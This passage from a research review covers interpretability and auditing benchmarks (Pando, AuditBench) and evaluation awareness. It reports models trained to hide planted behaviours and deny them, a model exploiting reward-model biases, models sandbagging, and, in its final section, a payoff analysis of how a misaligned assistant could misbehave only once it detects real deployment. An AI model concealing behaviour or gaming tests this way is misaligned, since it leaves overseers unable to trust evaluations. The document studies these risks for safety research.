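Asking the models was the best method when they gave faithful explanations and the worst when they gave misleading ones. Agents that asked the misleading models also tended to include the false fields in their rules. Relevance patching beat the baseline by 3.7 to 6.4 points, regardless of which kind of explanation the models had learned to give. The logit lens, the SAE and circuit tracing never beat the baseline by more than half a point, and circuit tracing fell about two points below it in two of the three groups.

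Tree voting, in the last row, generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten answers, and lets the rest vote on each new case. It doesn't look inside the model, yet it beat the baseline in every group and almost matched relevance patching on the misleading models. The ten answers therefore contained information that GPT-5.1 had failed to use, and some of relevance patching's gain may come from helping GPT-5.1 use it. Tree voting has an unfair advantage because it was designed with the knowledge that the rule is a small tree. But a stricter test of whether a tool reveals anything new would add the tool's scores to tree voting, for example by giving more votes to trees that use high-scoring fields, and check whether the votes become more accurate.

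The gain also varied with the number of answers agents saw and how the models were trained. When agents saw only three answers, relevance patching led the baseline by about ten points in the groups with misleading or no explanations. The researchers trained most of the models on about 1,000 different wordings of the cases. With ten answers, relevance patching led by 6.3 points on the car models without explanations that were trained this way, compared with 2.2 points on models trained on a single prose format.

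Deeper trees reduced accuracy for every method. The next table compares relevance patching with the baseline on models without explanations. The field score (F1) combines what share of the fields in the agent's rule matter and what share of the fields that matter appear in the rule.

| Tree depth | Accuracy with RelP | Accuracy with answers only | Field score with RelP | Field score with answers only |
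| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 98.6 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 44.5 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 34.0 |

At depth 4, every method in the first table scored between about 57% and 61%. A program that copied the model's answer to the most similar of the ten cases scored 59%, so the language-model agents hardly improved on it.

Relevance patching still helped agents identify the relevant fields at depth 4, where its lead in field score was nearly 23 points, up from 6 at depth 1. About 81% of the fields its agents named were relevant, compared with 50% for the baseline. But a depth-4 tree contains 15 questions, and knowing which fields they concern isn't enough to work out the thresholds or the answers at the ends of the branches. An auditor who only wanted to know whether a model's decisions depended on, say, the level of oversight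 might find relevance patching more useful than its accuracy suggests.

### Why gradients helped

To find out why the tools differed, Zhong and colleagues calculated each tool's score for each two-valued field in the 80 car models trained without explanations. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from which field it was, how much from its value, and how much from whether the planted rule used it.

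| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, favouring unusual features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradients | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The average relevance-patching score for brand was 3.0 when the rule ignored brand and 10.2 when the rule used it. The corresponding logit-lens scores were −9.9 and −9.5 for brand, and −1.7 and −0.9 for price, so price scored higher than brand on the logit lens whichever of them affected the decision. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the logit lens and most of the SAE methods detect what information a model represents about a case, whereas gradients detect how the model uses that information. For example, a model has to represent a car's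 colour to read the description, even if it then ignores the colour when making its decision.

The SAE analysis depends on the features' descriptions as well as the features themselves. The researchers measured how strongly, or how often, features whose descriptions mentioned a field were active. With one method, no active feature had a description that mentioned colour, even in models that used colour to decide. This measure would have missed any feature that responded to colour but had a vague or wrong description. The result applies to an auditor who relies on the published descriptions, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

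The testbed also suits gradients. Each field has its own words in the input, so adding up the scores of those words gives the quantity the agent needs. If a model's decision depended on something spread across a conversation, such as whether the user seemed inexperienced, it would not be obvious which words' scores to add up. In the forum post *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, one of the researchers gives this as a reason to trust the benchmark's negative results more than its positive ones.

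### What the held-out cases test

An agent sees ten cases drawn at random from the 100, so the other 90 come from the same distribution. In that sense, Pando measures R_S, the error on fresh cases from the sampled region, and does not measure R_U. A held-out case can still follow a branch of the tree that none of the ten followed, and this becomes common as the tree grows.

A tree of depth d has 2^d branches. If they are about equally common, the chance that ten random cases all miss the branch of a new case is

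(1 − 1/2^d)^10.

This is about 6% at depth 2, 26% at depth 3 and 52% at depth 4. Someone who knew every question in the tree but had to guess the answer on unseen branches would score about 97%, 87% and 74% at those depths. The agents scored 90%, 71% and 61% with relevance patching. Unseen branches therefore explain much of the difficulty at depth 4, but the agents also failed to recover the questions.

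The depth of a tree overstates the complexity of some rules. Zhong and colleagues write that each rule depends on exactly as many fields as its tree has levels, but they assigned the answers at the ends of the branches partly at random, so two branches can end in the same answer and make a question irrelevant. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the car models and found that half of the rules at depth 2 depended on only one field. They also calculated that the best one-field rule for each model would average 70.5% at depth 4, well above the 61% that agents reached with relevance patching. The comparison favours the one-field rule, since Wang and colleagues chose it using all 100 answers, but it suggests that agents could have gained several points by finding one good question, without recovering the rest of the tree.

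All nine methods that Wang and colleagues ran on these models did better when a single field nearly reproduced the rule. Rank correlations within each depth ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. An agent's high score on held-out cases therefore often indicates that the rule was simple, and is weaker evidence that the agent could predict a model with several interacting conditions.

Zhong and colleagues have released the planted rules and the agents' predictions for each case, so other researchers could calculate a degradation ratio for each tool by comparing branches that an agent had seen with those it hadn't. The existing models would also allow a harder test. One field in the policy scenario is whether the system is in evaluation or deployment. Ten random cases nearly always include both, but a safety tester usually sees only evaluation. Giving the agent ten evaluation cases and scoring it on deployment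 cases would test whether a white-box tool can reveal a condition that never varied in the sample.

### A search over 78 variants

One part of the study does test transfer to new settings. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to improve on the interpretability agents. It developed 78 variants in about 25 hours with roughly $600 of API credit, using only car models trained without explanations. The researchers then tested the result on the other two scenarios and on models with misleading explanations.

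| Accuracy (%) | Cars, no explanations | Films and policies, no explanations | All scenarios, misleading explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient attribution | 76.8 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 80.7 | 79.2 | 78.7 |
| Best agent from the search | 82.7 | 80.6 | 79.5 |

The best agent's error rose from 17.3% on cars to 19.4% on films and policies, a degradation ratio of about 1.12. The ratio for ordinary relevance patching was 1.08, so developing the agent on cars alone seems to have done little harm. However, the change of scenario was also small, because every scenario has ten labelled fields and a hidden tree, and only the subject differs.

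The search improved on relevance patching by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error. It combined relevance patching with asking the model, then added ways to use the ten answers better, such as testing single-field rules against them and telling GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule. More than 45 experiments were discarded, including ones with SAE features, attention weights and probes.

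The advice to start simple hurt results on deeper trees. For one language model that answered questions about cars, the planted rule depended on colour, horsepower and drivetrain. The agent wrote that the answer was yes only for white cars with front-wheel drive, and scored 75%. Its list of candidate rules included horsepower, but it stopped once two fields explained most of the examples.

Random variation makes small improvements hard to recognise. In a quick test on four models, the same code scored 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on another, so Claude Code switched to a test on 40 models. Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching agent five times on one model of depth 3. Its scores ranged from 47% to 87%, and it proposed a different rule nearly every time. Averaging over 240 models removes most of this variation, but an auditor usually has one model and would have to repeat the analysis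 to know how stable the conclusion was. The researcher who wrote the forum post describes a similar mistake. They adjusted prompts until a tool worked on a few examples, then found that the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Does failure here imply failure elsewhere?

Zhong and colleagues argue that Pando gives a lower bound on the difficulty of auditing. Like Osband and colleagues, they think failure in a simple setting is informative. A tool that can't help recover a short rule about ten labelled fields is unlikely to explain the behaviour of a larger model in an unrestricted setting. They don't claim that real language models make decisions using decision trees.

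For some tools, though, Pando probably isn't easier than a real audit in every way that matters. The SAEs and circuit-tracing components were built for the original Gemma models, and the researchers didn't retrain them on the fine-tuned ones because of the cost and a concern that training SAEs on relevant data would in effect give the agent extra answers. To check whether narrow fine-tuning had changed the models too much for the tools to work, they trained some car models on a mixture that was one-fifth general text. This did not reliably help the SAE and circuit-tracing methods. The logit lens scored 82.8%, against 78.4% for the baseline, on models trained partly on web text, but the test used only 60 models and the advantage disappeared when the general text was instructions and replies.

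The planted rules are also arbitrary. A model is unlikely to already have a concept for "a white car with front-wheel drive and more than 350 horsepower", but it may well have one for flattery or deception. An SAE that doesn't help find the car rule might therefore still help find flattery or deception. AuditBench, a separate set of model organisms, covers behaviours of that kind. The way researchers plant a behaviour may matter too.

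The failures do not seem to be limited to small models with planted rules. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested three families of activation-based tools, including SAEs, in counterfactual experiments on the behaviour of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B. None of the tools helped a language model predict the results better than it did from the transcript alone. For Gemma, this was true of predictors from three companies, and one predictor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did significantly worse when given the SAE output. These findings support Pando's negative results in a less artificial setting, but they do not show whether relevance patching would still help there.

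## AuditBench: finding planted behaviours that models deny

The agents in Pando received ten fixed cases and knew that the answer was a rule about labelled fields. A developer who suspects that a new model has a hidden or unintended behaviour has no list of fields, and may not know what kind of behaviour to look for. Researchers call this open-ended search *alignment auditing*. They test it by planting a behaviour in a model, training the model to deny it, and asking an auditor who doesn't know what it is to find it.

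### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and to conceal this objective. Reward models score responses in place of human raters during training. If one gives higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, the language model can raise its score by adding chocolate to dishes that don't need it. The study used 52 such biases, all linked by the single objective of exploiting them.

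Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that not every team succeeded, even with tens of researcher-hours.

Finding one of the biases is easier than finding the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that used interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then tested and confirmed this. A developer could correct that habit and leave the objective in place. The agent, which could also chat with the model and analyse data, solved the whole game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

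People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start each time without that knowledge, so researchers can repeat the audit with different tools. But these results come from one model with one planted behaviour, so they can't show whether a tool would work on another model.

### Planting 14 behaviours and their denials

Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and planted each in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. All 56 models play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

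The four copies differ in how they learned the behaviour and how they learned to deny it. Two learned the behaviour from 3,000 demonstration conversations, in which an assistant shows it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents describing invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

After this training, many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to deny it. An automated questioner extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. The researchers trained one copy of each kind to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other copy with KTO, a stronger form of denial training that also penalises the original confessions.

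Sheshadri and colleagues report in their announcement of the benchmark that, before denial training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9%. After the stronger denial training, the rates were about 2% and 1%. An auditor therefore gains little by asking these models directly, which removes most of the elicitation confounder that Pando was designed to control for.

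### How an audit runs

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It is told that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour and asked to identify it. It can write system prompts, hold conversations with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must condense its findings into at most ten predictions.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the ten predictions with a description of the planted behaviour. The audit succeeds if at least one prediction captures the core of that behaviour, and vague observations do not count. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

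Three of the tools get text from the model in unusual ways. With *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. With *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With *text completion*, the model continues a piece of raw text, such as the start of a memo, outside any conversation. Each tool has a plain version, in which the agent writes its own prompts, and a *scaffolded* version, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent sees all the results.

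| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Plain versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Petri, a separate auditing program, held its own conversations with each model, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with the 14 behaviours. Honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activations that is meant to make its answers more honest, but it often made models claim to have faults they didn't have.

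The plain tools gave no improvement over ordinary conversation, while the scaffolded versions improved on it by 16 to 23 percentage points. Both versions use the same techniques, so the gain comes from the number and variety of the prompts.

One of the best examples is the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. It behaves normally in ordinary conversation, and the agent rarely found anything there. With scaffolded user sampling, the model had to write the user's messages, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as researchers from different companies and saw that the model responded to them differently. Among the copies with weaker denial training, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the one trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the one trained on demonstrations. The tool widened the sample to include an input that the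 agent had no reason to try, so the agent did not have to extrapolate from behaviour it had already seen.

### Documents and demonstrations

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and given weaker denial training, but in 22.2% of audits of models trained on demonstrations and given stronger denial training. In the second group, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with no extra tool, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

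The difference is clearest for the leading tool, scaffolded text completion, which succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with weaker denial training and 82.6% of those with stronger denial training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, and each of the four groups contains 14 models, so its average on models trained on demonstrations was only about 31%. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that raw text completion matches the format of the documents. A model trained on 40,000 reports about its own behaviour may simply generate another. Undesirable behaviour that arose in ordinary training would probably not be described in such reports, so the 31% seems more relevant to a real audit, although nobody knows which group real models resemble more. Separating the effect of the format from other differences between the groups would require controlled comparisons of training methods.

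White-box tools helped most on the easiest group, document-trained models with weaker denial training, where five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on demonstration-trained models with weaker denial training. After stronger denial training, they did worse on average than ordinary conversation, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on demonstration-trained models. The most useful tools were *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and a form of steering that pushes a model towards confessing. As in Pando, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little overall.

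This result surprised a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AuditBench*. Denial training had targeted confessions in the model's text, so one might expect a tool that reads activations to be less affected. The commenter considered the result meaningful evidence against using interpretability for audits. Another reader replied that it counted more against today's white-box tools than against white-box methods in general, because researchers had explored only a small part of what is possible. A low score could mean either that the tool revealed nothing or that the agent failed to use what it revealed.

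### The tool-to-agent gap

To separate the two, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a judge who knows the planted behaviour reads the tool's output and decides whether it would lead an auditor towards that behaviour. In another, Haiku 4.5 reads a fixed set of outputs and makes ten predictions without questioning the model. Some tools that did well in such tests did not improve the agent's audits. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

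For example, a model with one of the 14 behaviours, when asked to solve an impossible programming problem, writes code that returns the expected answers to the test cases and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE tool runs the model on 50 general questions and lists the most active features. For this model, the list included a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications".

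Someone who knows the secret can see why that feature matters, but the agent didn't. It asked the model generic questions about puzzles and coding, which the model could answer normally. The feature indicated the right subject but not the experiment needed to expose the behaviour, which was to set a problem with no solution, supply some test cases and read the resulting code closely.

The judge's knowledge of the answer therefore accounts for part of the gap, because recognising evidence for a given hypothesis is easier than thinking of the hypothesis. But agents could also have used their tools better. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could use prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

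A tool can also draw the agent away from methods that work. In 60 of 64 audits without extra tools, the agent identified the model that withholds information to protect animals. With Petri's summaries, it did so in only 37, because it relied on them and put about a third as many questions to the model. The summaries did help the agent identify the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41.

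Scaffolding narrows the gap by handling work that Haiku 4.5 does badly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve, so the ranking in the table may not hold for a stronger auditor. A developer choosing tools for a real audit would need to test them with the agent or people who will use them.

### Known truth about one behaviour

In Pando, researchers can check any prediction about a model's decisions against the planted tree. AuditBench's ground truth is a short description of one behaviour, so it doesn't cover the rest of what the model does, including habits already present in Llama and any side effects of the new training.

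To check for side effects, the researchers scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the model continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. Almost all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger denial training. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where the text the model was meant to produce was a user's message in about 11% of the pairs.

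An auditor who reported this would have been right about the model but would have earned no credit, because the report didn't match the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged by a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives. Later checks on three of the retrained models found smaller problems, such as made-up facts about PRISM-4 and occasional irrelevant or inappropriate remarks.

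The scoring rule ignores predictions that don't match the planted behaviour, so an agent can submit nine of them and still succeed if the tenth is right. This is sensible when some of the nine may describe real behaviour, but it means that the success rate doesn't measure false alarms. If every audit with the best tool submitted ten predictions, and each successful audit contained a single match, fewer than 6% of all the predictions would match. The rest could be mistakes, real side effects or habits of the original Llama.

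Testing each prediction on both the audited model and the original could sort these out. The researchers did something similar for the other oddities in their scan. They resampled responses about 17,000 times, and each oddity appeared in under 1% of cases. They suggest that these were chance products of sampling. But even a thorough check would cover only behaviours that some auditor had reported, because nobody has a list of the ones that every auditor missed.

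Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, and the agent starts with that information, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether a model has a problem at all. Kaur's argument about red-teaming applies here too, because a report of a hidden behaviour is informative only if the auditor rarely makes such reports about acceptable models.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the auditor could predict the model's behaviour in new cases. An auditor who wrote that PRISM-4 praises Anthropic's researchers would pass, but the description of the planted behaviour doesn't specify whether the model also praises Anthropic's lawyers or former employees, which are unsampled cases. AuditBench measures how often an auditor can name a behaviour, so it has no counterpart to R_S or R_U. Measuring the accuracy of predictions based on that name would need a separate test.

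### From 14 behaviours to a fifteenth

The 64 audits of each behaviour with each tool give a fairly precise success rate for that behaviour, but they are all attempts to find the same thing. For a new behaviour, the variation between behaviours matters more. If the agent always found some behaviours and never found others, the average of 35.5% without extra tools would have a standard error of

√(0.355 × 0.645/14) ≈ 0.13.

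That is the largest standard error possible for 14 success rates with this average. With an error that large, the average over a wider population of similar behaviours could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. This range assumes that the 14 were drawn at random from that population, but the researchers picked them. The success rate on a single new behaviour could be almost anything.

The researchers also had to adjust their tools using 12 models, which cover six of the 14 behaviours and are included in the overall success rates. The SAE tool's best result comes from one of these 12, a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, where SAE features raised the number of successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. The programming model, where SAE features didn't help, was not among the 12. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but scores on the other eight behaviours would be a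 fairer guide to how the tools might do on a new one. The success with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers is more encouraging in this respect, because nobody adjusted the tools on that behaviour.

A behaviour outside AuditBench's 14 might also differ in kind from them. All 14 have short descriptions, since the researchers had to write one before they could plant the behaviour, and all come from narrow training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which tests methods on AuditBench, reports that such training changes a model's weights mainly in a few directions, and uses this to isolate the planted behaviour by comparing the model with its original. A behaviour that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace, and there might be no earlier version of the model without it.

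The best evidence about new behaviours comes from a later method, described in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 598 versions of Llama, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors only when asked to fix spelling. They trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make every version state its learned behaviour when asked. They then attached the adapter to AuditBench's models, none of which they had used to train it.

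An agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter's lead may be smaller than this, since the corrected version of AuditBench gives 58.0% for scaffolded text completion. Its transfer to different behaviours and training methods is more impressive than its ranking. In direct questioning, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

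The adapter did less well with the hidden objective from the 2025 game. On a replica of that model, it brought out 16 of the 52 biases across 100 questions, compared with 2 without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 without direct training. But the model never said that it was trying to score well with reward models, so a developer would have had a list of odd habits without an explanation.

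Shenoy and colleagues also measured false alarms for one kind of behaviour, deliberately hiding abilities. They used two models from another auditing game that do this, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses described the model as hiding its abilities in some way, compared with 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that don't hide theirs. A single such response would therefore only about double the odds that a model was hiding its abilities.

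A developer auditing a new model often can't compare it with an earlier version that lacks the behaviour. To imitate this, Shenoy and colleagues took two models that already had an AuditBench behaviour and trained new adapters on versions of them, without teaching the adapters to report that behaviour. With these adapters, the models described the behaviour in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers had added it after training the adapter. Without an adapter, they never described it.

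*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also tests behaviours that nobody planted. Its method, which fine-tunes a small part of a model to make a hidden behaviour more prominent, distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B. The paper then applies the method to Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express apparent distress in long conversations, and to a newer Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to do so. These two behaviours are closer to what a real audit has to find, but both were already known.

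## A model trained to behave differently when it detects a test

AuditBench includes a model that praises Anthropic's researchers but behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor can expose it by posing as one of those researchers, but posing doesn't help with a model that misbehaves only when it classifies the situation as real.

We can write a model's behaviour as f(x, p), where x is the task and p is the probability the model assigns to the situation being real. If p doesn't affect behaviour, a method only has to cope with changes in x, such as a new language or an unfamiliar kind of lie. If it does, a tester can copy a customer's task exactly and still see different behaviour, because some detail in the surrounding files or instructions has lowered p. Comparing the test tasks with real ones would not reveal the problem.

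### A threshold that tests don't reach

Suppose a model gains 1 from misbehaving in a real situation, where nobody catches it, and loses 9 if it misbehaves in a test. Behaving well gains nothing and loses nothing. The expected gain from misbehaving is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9,

which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

If p is 0.8 in every test, misbehaving has an expected value of −1, so the model always behaves well. By the rule of three, 10,000 such tests put the failure rate below 0.03%, and 10 million put it below 0.00003%. Both bounds are correct when p is 0.8. But if p rises above 0.9 in 20% of real uses, the model misbehaves in those uses. A method that learned from the tests would predict no misbehaviour anywhere, so R_S would be zero, R_U would be 20%, and the degradation ratio would be infinite.

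For a gain G and a loss L, the threshold is L/(L + G). With a gain of 1, raising the loss from 9 to 99 moves the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99. The model would then misbehave on fewer real occasions, but a test would also have to be more convincing to catch it.

Testers don't have to remove every clue. If 99% of a model's conversations are real and p starts at 0.99, the odds that a conversation is real start at 99 to 1. A clue must then be more than 11 times as common in tests as in real use to bring p below 0.9.

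### The strategic-testing argument

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests will stop being informative about advanced systems unless test designers allow for a system changing its behaviour when it detects a test. The argument doesn't require a system to have desires or understand anything. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers tried to keep digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

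To make the argument precise, Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if no test reveals a vulnerability, deploys it and uses it 10,000 times. The assistant can write secure code or insert a vulnerability. The table shows what a misaligned assistant, one that prefers to write vulnerable code, would do under different assumptions. The 5% in the last row is invented.

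| Assumption | Chance of passing all the tests | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It writes vulnerable code 1% of the time, whatever the setting | 0.004% | 100 |
| It always knows whether it is in a test | 100% | 10,000 |
| It can never tell, and picks the best single rate | 37% | about 10 |
| It can tell for certain in 5% of real uses, and never in tests | 100% | 500 |

The first row describes the usual reasoning behind a test. If the company initially thought the assistant was as likely to be misaligned as not, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. This holds only if the assistant's rate is fixed in advance.

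In the third row, the assistant does best with the rate q that maximises its chance of passing multiplied by its gains afterwards,

(1 − q)^1000 × 10,000q.

The assistant's best q is 1/1,001. Testing then gives the company a 63% chance of catching the assistant and limits the damage if it passes. The result is sensitive to the invented payoffs, though. If a secure answer in deployment were worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as a vulnerable one, its best q would be zero.

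The last row is the most worrying. Because 5% of real uses contain something that could not appear in a test, the assistant can write secure code until it sees such a sign of deployment, and more tests would not catch it. With the same payoffs, waiting for a conclusive sign becomes the best policy once more than about one real use in 1,000 contains one. If the company ran 10,000 tests, one in 10,000 would be enough, so a larger test makes waiting more attractive. If instead tests often contain signs that they are tests, and real uses contain no signs that they are real, the absence of a sign suggests deployment. The assistant may then misbehave in a test that happens to contain no sign.

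These results assume that the assistant cares only about what happens in deployment, has no memory of earlier tasks and pursues its aims competently. They also assume that the company recognises every vulnerability. Kovařík and colleagues relax this last assumption and find that a misaligned assistant would shift to harms that the company can't recognise. They present the models as illustrations and warn against assuming that a result about a model holds in the real world.

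They also consider the reply that white-box methods will reveal this kind of scheming. They answer that a system could come to defeat those methods too, although this might be harder than passing a standard benchmark. How far the argument applies to current models depends on whether those models can detect tests and whether doing so changes their behaviour.

### How well models detect tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools.

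*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, choosing the most revealing questions for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

Some of this ability may have little to do with noticing a test. Agents with tools produced 44% of the real transcripts but 24% of the test transcripts, so a rule that called every agent transcript real would score about 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that every model judged transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the judgements.

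Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

Models' ability to detect tests seems to be improving quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that each generation of its models is better at this, and that a setting which seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next. The clues include inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

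### What models say about being tested

Most developers measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for statements that it is being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

A low figure is harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness had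 fallen.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same gap inside six open-weight models. A simple probe separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But within a set of test prompts, the probe's score hardly predicted which responses would mention a test, and for most of the models it did no better than a random direction. The probe may have detected the prompts' format, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the real users' prompts came from chat logs.

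Their measure of stated awareness also changed with the grading instructions. A second language model graded each response from 0 to 3 and was told to choose the lower grade when unsure. It graded 3–6% of responses from the fine-tuned Olmo 3 models above zero. When it graded the same responses from 0 to 100, more than half scored above zero, mostly near the top of the scale. Rates from different laboratories may therefore differ because of their grading instructions.

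One partial solution is to use the same grader to compare how often a model mentions tests during testing and in real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for the language model Beam, which mentioned tests about as often on its developer's safety prompts as in ordinary use, except on a jailbreak test. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which makes silence even harder to interpret.

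### Whether awareness changes behaviour

OpenAI's system card distinguishes *verbalized metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from *oversight gaming*, in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Only oversight gaming makes the test misleading.

There is evidence that models often detect tests without behaving differently. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that looked for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model obeys depending on whether it believes it is being observed. The gap exceeded 1% in only 5 of 25 models. On this evidence, finding that a typical model can detect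 tests gives an evaluator little reason to discard the results.

Heidari and colleagues describe other experiments that did find an effect. In one, awareness of being tested raised the refusal rate of the model Kimi K2.5. In another, models took covert actions less often when they reasoned about tests. In a third, models scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, even though the models never mentioned a test. Editing a model's statements would miss that kind of effect, so the small effects that Knecht and colleagues found don't rule it out. The 5 models out of 25 also matter, because a safety test has to work on the specific model being tested, not just on average.

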